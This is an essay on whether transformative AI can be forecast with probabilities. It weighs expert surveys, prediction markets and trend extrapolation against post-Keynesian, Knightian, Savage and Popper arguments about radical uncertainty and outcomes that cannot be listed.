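# Forecasting Transformative AI under Radical Uncertainty

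## Transformative AI, and what a forecast of it claims

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. No AI has done this yet, but forecasters assign dates and probabilities to it, and governments, companies and funders may use those numbers to decide how much to spend on safety or how soon to regulate. Post-Keynesian economists object that past data cannot justify such numbers when a process is unique and shapes its own future. Bayesians reply that a probability is a degree of belief and doesn't require repeated trials.

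The two camps are arguing about radical uncertainty, which is uncertainty that nobody can resolve or express as probabilities, often because nobody can list all the possible outcomes. Whether transformative AI is a case of it depends partly on which event a forecaster is predicting, and forecasters often use the same words for different events.

### What counts as transformative

The term goes back to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving, where Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that leaves so much to judgement, Karnofsky added a longer version, under which any one of three things is enough:

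- AI that could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing some technology that then drives such a transition.
- AI that could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016 or more than half of its wages.
- AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that becomes advanced enough to drive such a transition directly.

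Karnofsky conceded that neither version strictly implies the other. His colleague Luke Muehlhauser later reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* (2019) that most people who encountered the short version misunderstood it.

Most forecasts are about a related milestone rather than transformative AI itself. In surveys this is usually high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which has been defined in two ways. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) asked experts about machines that could do the work of most professions at least as well as an ordinary person. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) used the same term but set a much higher standard, requiring unaided machines to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It also asked about "full automation of labour", the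 point at which machines could do the same for every occupation.

HLMI covers every task and full automation of labour covers every occupation, so the two definitions are nearly equivalent. Yet when Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, the pooled answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, and only the full automation question followed questions about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon. Some respondents may also have forecast actual adoption, although the instructions read "feasibility, not adoption". Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make this mistake in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the policy research organisation RAND,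 where they describe full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the loosest of these terms. It means roughly a machine that can do any intellectual work a person can, but some forecasters define it more precisely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every primarily non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

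HLMI, full automation and AGI all describe what machines can do, while transformative AI, at least in Karnofsky's short version, describes their effect on the world. A system that is superb at a few branches of science and poor at everything else might therefore be transformative without being AGI, which is why Karnofsky wanted the more inclusive term. AGI might also exist for years inside one company, or be held back by regulation, while the economy carries on much as before.

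### Timing, economic effect and catastrophe

Public debate about AI forecasts tends to conflate three questions: when a given system will arrive, how it will affect the economy, and whether it will lead to catastrophe.

Sarma and colleagues distinguish the existence of a capability from its deployment in widely used products, and both from the start of measurable effects on productivity, jobs or security. The gaps between these stages can be long. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories adopted electricity. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so the lag for AI may be shorter. Even so, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

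Metaculus, an online platform that pools its users' predictions, has separate questions on when AGI will arrive and how fast the world economy will grow afterward. On one day in 2026, the median date for the first general AI system was November 2030, from about 1,900 forecasters. The median forecast for world economic growth five years after AGI was 7.4 percent a year. That is faster than the few percent typical of the last two centuries, but far below the tenfold acceleration that some researchers use as their working test of transformative AI. By that test, Metaculus users expect that AGI will not yet have transformed the economy five years after it arrives. Only 35 people had answered the growth question, so its median deserves little weight, but it shows that a date for AGI leaves out the size of its economic effects.

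Catastrophe also needs its own forecast, though its probability depends partly on the pace of AI progress. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated the chance that AI directly causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert gave 2 percent by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and 10 percent if AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. A single probability of disaster that doesn't specify the pace it assumes therefore combines a forecast of timing with a forecast of harm.

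### Where the numbers come from

Expert surveys collect dates or probabilities from people in the field and average them. Grace and colleagues, for example, collected three year-probability pairs from each respondent, fitted a smooth curve to each set and averaged the curves. Forecasting tournaments and prediction markets pool the judgements of many forecasters and reward accuracy with points or money.

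Trend extrapolation extends a measured series into the future. One widely used series is the time horizon, which is the length of the tasks an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the tasks take people. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the horizon at 50 percent success had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Compute-based models estimate how much computing power a human-level system would need, often by comparison with the brain, and project when that much will be available. The best known is Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors* model of 2020. Scenarios describe one possible future in detail. The most widely discussed example is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), who later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

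In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a standing panel of experts about AGI, using its own definition of the term. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Multiplying these conditional probabilities by 80 percent gives about a 40 percent chance by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065, though this is only a rough guide because the figures are medians of separate answers. The panel's overall probability of AGI therefore reaches 50 percent later than the headline year of 2050.

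The same experts also judged how large AI's impact will be by 2040, on a scale where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. On average, they gave a 35 percent chance of level 9 or above, yet their AGI answers imply only about a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039. They may expect a transformation from systems that fall short of AGI, as Karnofsky's definition allows. A few very high answers may have raised the average, whereas they would have had little effect on a median. The answers may also be inconsistent.

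The other figure comes from trends and a model. On 10 November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) put the chance of "top-expert-dominating AI" before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. This means AI that is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work. The forecasters' group, the AI Futures Project, also produced *AI 2027*.

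Much of the two-decade gap between these forecasts has to be a real disagreement about how AI will develop. Definitions do not explain it, because Lifland and colleagues set the higher bar for ability and still expect it sooner. The panel's question also requires commercial release, a price ceiling and a majority vote, but those could hardly account for two decades. Timing may explain some of the gap, since half a year of rapid progress separates the forecasts, and Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI Progress Wasn't Overhyped. Almost Everyone Underestimated It* that most forecasts of the preceding 18 months had been too slow.

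### Risk, uncertainty and degrees of belief

The objection to a figure like "35 to 65 percent" relies on a distinction that the economist Frank Knight drew in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. An insurer of a hundred thousand houses faces risk, because it does not know which houses will burn next year but can estimate from past fires roughly how many will, and set its premiums accordingly. A firm launching a product unlike anything on sale faces uncertainty, because it can say what might happen but has no record from which to calculate the odds. Economists now call this Knightian uncertainty. Knight noted that people ordinarily use "risk" for uncertainty of any sort, and the phrase "AI risk" follows that ordinary usage.

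A Bayesian thinks the firm's managers can still have a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability, and can revise it as they learn more. Their prior is the credence they hold before taking a given piece of evidence into account. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* gives the example of a founder who says "My startup is going to be the next Google." The vast majority of startups end up nothing like Google, so the prior for this claim is tiny, and the founder needs strong evidence to overcome it.

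It is much less obvious where a prior should come from when an event has no precedent. Karnofsky describes one attempt to set one, a 2021 report on "semi-informative priors". The report used only how long people had been trying to build AGI, how much effort they had put in, and the fact that they had not succeeded. Its best guess was an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1 to 18 percent. Karnofsky, who also considered the details of AI research, put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at more than 10 percent.

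Nobody can look inside a credence to see whether it is correct, but forecasters can keep a record. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen: of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70 percent, about 70 percent occur. A scoring rule grades each forecast once the outcome is known. The commonest, the Brier score, is the squared distance between the probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

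(*p* − *o*)²

A lower score is better. Suppose Ann gives 80 percent to a company releasing a new model by June, and Ben gives 30 percent. If the company releases it by then, Ann scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and Ben scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. Someone who says 50 percent to everything scores 0.25 every time. The rule also rewards honesty, because if Ann's real credence is *q* and she announces *p*, her expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is smallest when she announces *q*.

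Comparing forecasters this way takes many outcomes. Suppose one forecaster gives 10 percent to each of a series of unlikely events, another gives 1 percent, and the true frequency is 10 percent. That difference matters a great deal to a policymaker. But if a single event fails to occur, their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.0001 (lower is better), so the forecaster who was wrong about the odds looks better. It takes about 180 independent events before the better forecaster's lead is twice its standard error, and transformative AI will arrive at most once.

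Forecasters therefore have to rely on their track records on other questions, and Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved AGI forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but how that success decays on less ordinary ones is an open problem.

### What taming the uncertainty would take

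To make the uncertainty about transformative AI manageable, a forecaster would need a number that is justified, checkable, and useful for decisions. Post-Keynesians mainly doubt that the number can be justified. They argue that if the process is non-ergodic, meaning that averages over the one history we have need not match averages over all possible histories, then past frequencies are no guide to the odds. Bayesians think a sensible prior and consistent updating can justify a credence without such frequencies. Checking the number is difficult for everyone, as the Brier score shows. Even a well-founded number may not improve decisions. Sarma and colleagues point out that someone who knows an event has a 20 percent chance still knows little about whether a particular course of action would change that chance.

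Karnofsky's original forecast is a good one to check against these requirements because he was so frank about it. In 2016 he wrote that the timing of transformative AI shared many features with developments that are nearly impossible to forecast, and that the only defensible position was very high uncertainty. He still estimated at least a 10 percent chance within 20 years, with moderate confidence, and at least a 1 percent chance, with high confidence. He based this largely on undocumented conversations, which he admitted could not be expected to convince others. The 20 years end in 2036, but a single outcome will be very weak evidence about whether 10 percent was right. The estimate did affect a decision, since he wrote that without it Open Philanthropy would probably still have worked on AI but would not have ranked it so high.

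## The post-Keynesian case that past data cannot yield the probabilities

Post-Keynesian economists follow John Maynard Keynes in thinking that people make many of their most important economic decisions without knowing the odds. Their usual examples come from investment and finance. Keynes set out these ideas between 1921 and 1939, before AI research began, and the American economist Paul Davidson later restated them in the language of modern statistics.

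### Probabilities without numbers

Keynes (1921), in *A Treatise on Probability*, treated probability as a logical relation between evidence and a conclusion. He wrote *a*/*h* = α when the evidence *h* justifies believing the conclusion *a* to degree α. A statement is probable only relative to evidence, just as a town is distant only from somewhere else. What is probable therefore depends on what a person knows, but not on their taste, because the evidence determines how much belief is reasonable. Peden (2021), in *Probability and arguments*, calls the *Treatise* the seminal text of this "logical" interpretation of probability. Frank Ramsey, a founder of the rival Bayesian view, doubted that such relations exist.

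The comparison with distance also applies to forecasts that change. When a traveller reaches the town, it is still true that the town was three miles away earlier. Keynes argued that new evidence likewise gives a conclusion a new probability without showing that the old one was wrong. An AI forecaster who moves from 10 percent to 40 percent may have been reasonable both times.

Keynes thought that only a limited class of these relations have numbers. He anticipated the objection that underwriters at Lloyd's of London would put a figure on almost any risk, and replied that an underwriter's figure only has to exceed the risk and that much of it is arbitrary. In August 1912 Lloyd's quoted 60 percent for insurance against Woodrow Wilson winning the presidency, 30 percent for Taft and 20 percent for Roosevelt. These rates total 110 percent, so a broker who sold equal cover on all three would make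 10 percent whoever won, even if the separate rates were absurd. Keynes also doubted that two equally intelligent brokers with the same evidence would always name the same rate.

A good scoring rule rewards AI forecasters, unlike underwriters, for stating what they believe, but Keynes's doubt about the two brokers still applies to them. Although the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and the AI Futures Project had much the same public evidence in 2026, their dates for roughly comparable milestones are about two decades apart.

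Keynes thought that some probabilities can be ranked but not measured. If a thunderstorm breaks during a walk, the walker is less likely to get home alive, but not by any definite amount. He thought other probabilities cannot even be ranked. When the barometer is high but the clouds are black, there may be no rational answer to whether rain is more likely than not, and Keynes advised deciding about the umbrella on a whim, without wasting time on debate. Someone who takes this view could accept that progress in language models has made early AGI more probable and still refuse to say by how much.

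Keynes also distinguished the probability of a conclusion from the "weight" of the argument for it, meaning the amount of relevant evidence behind the argument. Suppose one urn holds black and white balls in equal numbers, and another holds them in unknown proportions. The probability of drawing white is one half in both cases, but the argument has more weight for the first urn. Relevant new evidence can raise or lower a probability, but it always adds weight.

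A single percentage doesn't show its weight, meaning the amount of evidence behind it. In 2016 Karnofsky gave transformative AI at least a 10 percent chance within 20 years. Somebody who studied ten more years of AI progress and still arrived at 10 percent would have much more evidence for the same number. Keynes suspected that a decision-maker ought to consider weight, but he couldn't think of a clear example and was unsure that the idea had much practical use. At most, weight is a reason for forecasters to report more than one figure.

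### What Keynes thought nobody could calculate

In *The General Theory of Employment*, an article replying to critics of his 1936 book *The General Theory*, Keynes (1937) explained what he meant by uncertainty. Roulette isn't uncertain in his sense, life expectancy is only slightly uncertain, and the weather is moderately uncertain. His examples of uncertain matters were the prospect of a European war, the price of copper and the interest rate twenty years ahead, the obsolescence of a new invention, and the position of private owners of wealth in 1970. For these, he wrote, there is "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever".

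Of Keynes's examples, the new invention is closest to AI. Predicting when transformative AI will arrive partly means predicting when a new invention will make existing ways of working obsolete, often over a horizon as long as the twenty years in his other examples.

Keynes knew that people have to act anyway, and he described the conventions they fall back on. He was writing about investors, but each convention has a close counterpart in AI forecasting:

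- Investors treat the present as a better guide to the future than past experience warrants. Trend extrapolation relies on a similar assumption, that the current rate of change will continue.
- They assume that existing prices sum up future prospects correctly. Users of prediction markets do the same when they read a price as a probability.
- They distrust their own judgement and copy the majority or the average, which is roughly what a reader of an expert survey does.

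Keynes warned that opinions formed this way can change suddenly and violently because they have so little basis. AI forecasts resemble these opinions but aren't worthless, because a forecasting platform scores its users' predictions. Users can therefore find out how well their conventions work on questions that resolve within a year or two, though they can't find out in time whether the conventions work for 2050.

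### The conditions that Tinbergen's method needed

Keynes made a more technical version of the case when he reviewed a study that the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen had written for the League of Nations. Tinbergen used statistics to explain business cycles, and he estimated how strongly profits, interest rates and other factors had driven investment. In his review, published in the *Official Papers* section of the *Economic Journal*, Keynes (1939) asked what conditions the data would have to meet for the method to work.

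The economist would first need a complete list of the significant causes, because omitting an important one distorts the estimated effects of the others. Every cause would also have to be measurable. Keynes thought this ruled out any problem in which government policy, the progress of invention or the state of expectations matters. The causes should be independent of each other, and the result shouldn't affect them. Tinbergen used profits to explain investment, although investment also affects profits.

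These conditions are hard to meet for AI. AI forecasters want to predict the progress of invention itself. Investment in AI depends on how fast the systems improve, and the systems improve faster when companies invest more.

Keynes put most emphasis on a further condition, that everything the model leaves out should stay uniform over time. If conditions in the 1920s differed from those in the 1890s, an average over both periods describes neither. He also showed how easily a trend can mislead. Tinbergen's American figures ran from 1919, a boom year, to 1933, a slump year, and a straight line between them showed the country declining by 20 percent. If Tinbergen had stopped in 1929, the line would have risen sharply.

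Past data also reveal little about the effect of a cause that has barely varied. Tinbergen found that interest rates had little effect on investment, but rates had hardly moved during the years he studied, so his data could not show what a large change would do. AI forecasters have a similar problem with the automation of AI research. AI systems did almost none of this research for most of the years behind today's trends, so those trends contain little information about what happens when AI systems do a lot of it.

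Keynes suggested testing a record by splitting it into shorter periods and analysing each one separately. If the results agree, there is "some ground for projecting our results into the future", though no guarantee that the conditions will last. Forecasters can run this test on METR's time-horizon series by calculating the doubling time for each period. Keynes also allowed that the statistical method might suit simpler problems, such as how many new wagons and locomotives railways buy as their traffic grows.

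### Davidson's argument from ergodicity

Paul Davidson co-founded the *Journal of Post Keynesian Economics*. *Paul Davidson (1930-2024) and the Founding of Post Keynesian Economics* (Galbraith, Palley and Vernengo, 2024) describes fundamental uncertainty as a central theme of his work. The mathematics he used to express this idea was new in the 1930s, and Keynes did not use it. Davidson's *What Makes Economists So Sure of Themselves, Anyway?* explains the argument to general readers.

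It begins with a stochastic process, which is a process whose outcomes depend on chance. Such a process could have produced many different histories, and the one that happens is called a realisation. Let *x*(*i*, *t*) be the value of some quantity, such as yearly economic growth, at date *t* in history *i*. There are two ways to average it:

- The time average follows one history *i* over *T* dates: (1/*T*) × [*x*(*i*, 1) + *x*(*i*, 2) + … + *x*(*i*, *T*)]
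- The ensemble average takes one date *t* across *N* possible histories: (1/*N*) × [*x*(1, *t*) + *x*(2, *t*) + … + *x*(*N*, *t*)]

In an ergodic process, the average over a single history matches the average across many parallel cases if the history is long enough. The same holds for other statistics, such as the spread of the values. For example, one person who throws a fair die ten thousand times will get an average close to 3.5, and so will ten thousand people who each throw it once.

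Davidson explains why economists want this property. A statistically reliable forecast for 2040 would ideally use a sample from 2040, which nobody can collect. If the economy is ergodic, a sample from the past will do instead, because past and future outcomes come from the same unchanging distribution. Davidson calls the future in this case "the statistical shadow of past and current market data". He traces the assumption to Paul Samuelson, who argued in 1969 that economics needed it in order to be a science. If the assumption fails, economists lose their justification for treating past data as a sample from the future, however much data they have.

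A process must be stationary to be ergodic, meaning that its statistical properties don't change over time, but a stationary process may not be ergodic. Suppose an urn holds one red ball and one blue ball, and each ball drawn is put back with another of the same colour. Before the first draw, the chance that any later ball will be red is 50 percent, and the process is stationary. But each draw makes its colour more likely on the next. One urn in four gives red on each of its first three draws, which leaves it with four reds and one blue, and an 80 percent chance of red on the next draw. Each urn's share of red balls eventually settles, usually at a different level from that of other urns, so a long record from one urn doesn't reveal the 50 percent average over all of them.

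DeLong (2017), in *Should-Read*, reposted a 2002 piece in which Daniel Davies argued that most processes with positive feedback are non-ergodic, and that most interesting economic processes have a lot of positive feedback. AI has some obvious candidates for such feedback. Better systems attract more investment, which pays for better systems, and engineers use today's models to write the code for the next ones.

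Someone who has watched one urn for a long time can predict its later draws very well, even though the process is non-ergodic. A mismatch between the two averages is therefore not enough to support Davidson's conclusion. To make past data useless, he also needs the rules of the process to change, as if someone could swap the balls in the urn. The economist Rod O'Donnell has disputed whether non-ergodicity captures what Keynes meant by uncertainty.

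In Davidson's account the rules do change, and people's actions today can permanently alter the nature of future outcomes, often in ways they don't foresee. He contrasts this with astronomy in *A Response to John Kay's Essay on the State of Economics*, published by the Institute for New Economic Thinking. Astronomers can predict an eclipse to within seconds, and nothing that Congress or the United Nations does will change its date. Economic outcomes depend on what governments, firms and households decide. Davidson treats Keynes's complaint that conditions are not uniform over time as enough to show that the economy is non-ergodic.

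Davidson's more careful claim is that the odds of some future events may not exist yet. He overstates the contrast with an ergodic world when he writes that everything in it is already predetermined. Dice throws are ergodic, but only their odds are fixed in advance.

That claim leads Davidson to distinguish his view from Nassim Taleb's Black Swan, a rare and extreme event that takes people by surprise. Davidson reads a Black Swan as an unlikely draw from a distribution that already exists. His argument implies that a forecaster who treats transformative AI this way, as something that happens once in many centuries, like the industrial revolution, may be looking for a rate that does not exist.

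### Decisions that cannot be repeated

Davidson's (1991) *Is Probability Theory Relevant for Uncertainty?* distinguishes routine decisions, for which conditions might be ergodic, from crucial ones, for which they probably aren't. A shopkeeper who orders milk every morning makes a routine decision. He can learn from hundreds of similar mornings, and today's order has little effect on tomorrow's customers.

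The British economist George Shackle called a decision crucial if making it destroys the conditions in which it was made, so nobody can repeat it in the same circumstances and count how often it turns out well. A firm that spends nearly all its capital on a new kind of factory can't return to its position before the investment. By the time it learns whether the factory is profitable, its rivals, suppliers and workers have adjusted to the factory.

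Steven Hail, writing about Davidson for ERA, an Australian economic reform group, quotes Shackle's description of a decision as "a cut between past and future". Shackle held that the future does not exist yet and that people partly create it through their decisions. On this view, better research wouldn't uncover the probabilities, because there is nothing yet to uncover.

Some decisions that AI companies and governments make fit Shackle's description. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can't recall them once other people have copies. A government that blocks exports of advanced chips may prompt the targeted country to build its own chip industry, and lifting the ban later won't undo that. Other decisions are closer to the shopkeeper's. A laboratory trains many small models before a large one, and its engineers can use the small ones to predict how the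 large one will perform.

### AI as a single history

Researchers who connect this kind of uncertainty with AI have tended to ask how well AI copes with it. Smith (2016), in *Idealizations of Uncertainty, and Lessons from Artificial Intelligence*, argued that AI systems working without human help were no nearer to solving the problems posed by Keynesian uncertainty. AI systems have since become far better forecasters, but mainly on ordinary questions, whereas Smith was concerned with radically uncertain conditions. Townsend, Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Futures Computable?*, considered how Knightian uncertainty bears on the AI tools that entrepreneurs use to gather and analyse information. In both papers AI is the forecaster, so applying the argument to forecasts of AI itself requires working from Davidson's definitions.

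The first difficulty is that AI has had only one history. Kirstein (2015), in *From the Ergodic Hypothesis in Physics to the Ergodic Axiom in Economics*, illustrates the general problem with a lottery. Economists value a ticket by averaging over every possible outcome, as if a losing player could share the winnings of a luckier self in a parallel world. A real player has one life and gets one outcome at a time. A forecaster of AI is in a similar position. METR's series from 2019 to 2025 is a time average from one realisation, and nobody can rerun those years with different chip prices or a different set of companies to see how much the trend would vary.

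Comparing companies or countries doesn't solve this, because their histories are connected. AI laboratories buy many of the same chips, hire from one another and read the same papers, so ten of them improving at similar rates is much weaker evidence than ten independent observations. Earlier transformations don't solve it either. Karnofsky's definition refers to the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and two cases are too few for a stable frequency even if they are similar enough to AI to count. A second AI transition wouldn't be a useful repeat, because the economy would no longer resemble the one that produced the earlier data.

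A second difficulty is that the date of AGI, unlike the date of an eclipse, depends on people's choices. A prediction that AGI will arrive in 2035 is partly a prediction about how much a small number of companies will spend and what a few governments will allow, and these companies and governments may react to the prediction. Physical limits on chip production and electricity supply, however, narrow their choices.

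Developers are also training models with more computing power than anyone has used before, and they are having the models do more of the research. A trend fitted to earlier years describes progress when humans did nearly all of that work. The trend may well continue, but we can't justify expecting it to from the past record alone, without an understanding of what drives progress.

These difficulties affect forecasts of capabilities, economic effects and catastrophe to different degrees. Capabilities have a measured record, and some of their causes, such as computing power, can also be measured. Economic effects also depend on regulation, prices and how firms reorganise, where expectations matter a great deal. Catastrophe has no record of its own, and its likelihood depends on precautions people haven't yet chosen.

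### What remains forecastable

Davidson wrote that the future is uncertain "in some but not necessarily all economic dimensions", and Keynes accepted odds for roulette, life insurance and, up to a point, the weather. Neither position rules out a forecast of how well next year's models will do on a particular test. The claim that past data cannot yield the probabilities is strongest for distant outcomes that depend on many crucial decisions.

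Keynes's theory also leaves room for judgements without numbers. In 1937 he could consistently have thought a European war more probable than it had been ten years earlier, and planned accordingly, while denying that anyone could calculate the chance. Davies likewise allowed that people can have opinions about the future of a non-ergodic system. He objected that economists call these opinions "expectations", as if they had a firm connection to the data.

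Some economists who take radical uncertainty seriously want more kinds of forecasting models. Hynes, Armstrong and Kirman (2025), in *Forecasting and Policy When "We Simply Do Not Know"*, discussed the Bank of England's review of its own forecasts and urged the Bank to stop relying on a single framework. They recommended combining models that assume markets reach equilibrium with simulations that don't, since each may reveal something different about the economy.

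Davidson mainly attacked economists who assume that people's subjective probabilities match the objective ones that govern the future. Most AI forecasters don't claim this. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, for example, gives credences that weren't calculated from how often something happened in similar histories. Davidson's argument prevents the panel from claiming such frequencies as support. To show that the credences are unreasonable, he would also have to refute the Bayesians, who don't think a degree of belief needs a frequency behind it.

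## The argument that the possible outcomes cannot be listed

Even a Bayesian who doesn't base credences on frequencies needs a set of outcomes to assign them to. A forecaster lists outcomes that exclude each other, makes sure that one of them must happen, and divides 100 percent among them. If she leaves an outcome out, she has in effect given it zero, and the outcomes on her list get shares that are too large. Critics say that nobody can complete the list for AI. This objection would stand even if someone found a sound probability for every outcome people have thought of.

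The argument has little force against yes-or-no questions, because the two answers cover every possibility. Either most of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel will agree by 2100 that AGI exists, or they won't. The argument matters much more when a forecaster asks what AGI would do to the economy or how AI might cause a catastrophe, because she then has to list the possible outcomes herself.

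### Small worlds and large ones

The British economists John Kay and Mervyn King gave the best-known recent version of this argument in their book *Radical Uncertainty* (2020). In a later essay, *Ergodicity*, Kay distinguishes puzzles from mysteries. A puzzle is completely specified and has one solution, which competent people will accept once someone has found it. A mystery is incompletely described, and it may be unclear even afterward what the best choice was. Kay's example is Barack Obama's decision to send special forces to Osama bin Laden's compound. The raid succeeded and Jimmy Carter's attempt to rescue the American hostages in Iran failed, but Obama may only have been luckier.

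Kay thinks radical uncertainty has three main causes. One, which Davidson also gives, is that the underlying process changes over time. The others are that questions are often vague and that people often can't identify all the possible outcomes.

Forecasters can make a vague question precise by defining its terms, but this can make the answer less useful. The British weather service counts 0.1 millimetres as rain, so a forecast that rain is certain somewhere in the country doesn't help a family decide whether to postpone a wedding. Kay has the same complaint about Philip Tetlock, a political scientist who studies forecasting and asks questions such as when American airport security will next screen 2.3 million travellers a day for three days running. Kay argues that Tetlock, in making his questions precise, has abandoned the vaguer ones that decision-makers want answered. The Forecasting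 Research Institute's definition of AGI, with its 90th-percentile professional and its price ceiling, has this drawback too. An education minister wants to know what schools should teach in 2040, and the date on which a system meets that definition is only part of the answer.

In an article from the first months of the covid pandemic, Kay gives the wheel as an example of an outcome that nobody could have identified beforehand, because imagining it would have amounted to inventing it. Kay and King had already written in their book that people should expect a pandemic, but Kay thinks it makes no sense to ask how probable an outbreak in Wuhan in December 2019 was. Many AI dangers resemble the pandemic, because people have described them and disagree about the odds. The objection in this section is about dangers that, like the wheel, nobody can identify in advance.

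The distinction between small and large worlds comes from Leonard Jimmie Savage, an American statistician and one of the founders of modern Bayesian theory. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first published in 1954) describes a decision as a choice among acts, each of which has a consequence in every possible state of the world. In Savage's example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and wonders whether the sixth is rotten. If the cook also doesn't know whether one rotten egg spoils an omelette, Savage lists four states instead of two. A decision-maker can add states in this way only for the things she knows she doesn't know.

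Taken to its extreme, the theory would have each person make a single decision, a policy for the rest of life that covers every contingency. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" and wrote that people cannot even plan a picnic or play chess that way. Instead, they isolate a small world, simple enough to examine in advance, and apply the theory there. He could give no rules for choosing a small world and suspected that the choice depended on judgement and experience.

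He did look for a test. The probabilities that someone's choices reveal inside the small world ought to match those she would hold if she considered everything. Savage found that a small world can satisfy all his axioms and still fail this test, because the revealed probability *Q* of an event *B* is related to the real credence *P* as follows:

*Q*(*B*) = *P*(*B*) × (value of winning the prize if *B* happens) ÷ (average value of winning the prize)

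Suppose Carla thinks AGI by 2040 is 50 percent likely, but expects a $1,000 prize to be worth a third as much to her in a world with AGI, because goods would be cheap. Averaged over both possibilities, the prize is worth two-thirds of what it would be without AGI. The probability inferred from her choices among bets is therefore 0.5 × ⅓ ÷ ⅔, or 25 percent, even though she has broken none of the axioms.

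Savage thought the danger of being misled in this way was remote. His example of a safe case was a lottery for a car, where the number on a ticket doesn't affect what the car is worth. But he had no test for safe cases that people could apply without considering the larger world, and he called that "ground for caution". Transformative AI is unlike the lottery because it would change the value of almost anything a forecaster could win.

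### Popper on knowledge that nobody has yet

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that the future is bound to contain things missing from anyone's list. As McDonough (2021) explains in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, Popper reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict its future growth by rational or scientific methods. He concluded that nobody can predict the future course of history, and that there can be no theory of history comparable to theoretical physics. He defended the crucial second premise by pointing out that people can't know today what they will only know tomorrow.

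McDonough gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation from the trend in population and the limits on resources. Malthus could not know what people would later learn about growing food. This problem is greater for AI forecasters, because the growth of knowledge is what they are trying to predict, not just something that might upset their predictions.

One reply is that Popper's premise is true only by definition. According to Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History*, Popper defines future knowledge as knowledge that people don't have now, which doesn't prove there will be any. The article still considers many unforeseen discoveries likely, but because there have been so many in the past, which is an inductive argument and not a logical proof. Herbert Marcuse (1959), in *Notes on the Problem of Historical Laws*, objected that historical conditions shape the growth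 of knowledge in turn, so somebody who understood the conditions might predict some of the growth. Lagerspetz (2004), in *Predictability and the growth of knowledge*, defends Popper against several critics but concludes that Popper's argument rests on a weak form of the historicism he was attacking.

Even if Popper's premise is sound, it applies only to the content of discoveries. People at the start of the twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to build one. Nobody in 2019 could have listed the techniques behind the next six years of growth in AI time horizons, yet that growth was fairly steady. A rate can be steady when many small discoveries contribute to it, because no single one matters much. But if AGI depends on one missing idea, its date may be as hard to predict as the idea itself.

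Popper accepted some social predictions, such as an economist's claim that certain developments will occur under certain conditions. "If computing power keeps growing at this rate, systems will pass this test by 2030" has that form. His argument is much more damaging to predictions of what people will do with the systems, or what the systems will do, because those actions depend on exactly what someone discovers.

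### Scenario writers and underwriters

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) open *Dark Speculation* with the science fiction writer Frederik Pohl's remark that a good story should predict the traffic jam and not the automobile. They argue that frontier AI goes beyond Knightian uncertainty, because analysts know neither the possible events nor their probabilities. By contrast, a regulator worried that a new drug may damage the liver already knows what liver damage looks like and how much harm it does.

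Their proposal is a method for lengthening the list. They sort catastrophic events into those nobody has imagined, those somebody has imagined but nobody has seen, and those that have happened. Their model assumes that nobody forgets, so events move only from unimagined towards observed. Left alone, history would move them slowly and at great cost. Scenario writers can move them sooner:

1. An agency writes a detailed account of one catastrophe, such as a terrorist who uses an AI system to design a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway.
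2. Insurance underwriters estimate how often such an event would happen and how large the loss would be.
3. The agency combines these figures with estimates for events that have happened, publishes the result and writes another scenario.

Carpenter and colleagues keep the writers apart from the underwriters so that the underwriters can treat even a frightening story sceptically and give it a very low frequency. They also want each story to include at least one point where somebody could have prevented the disaster, which gives governments and companies ideas for precautions.

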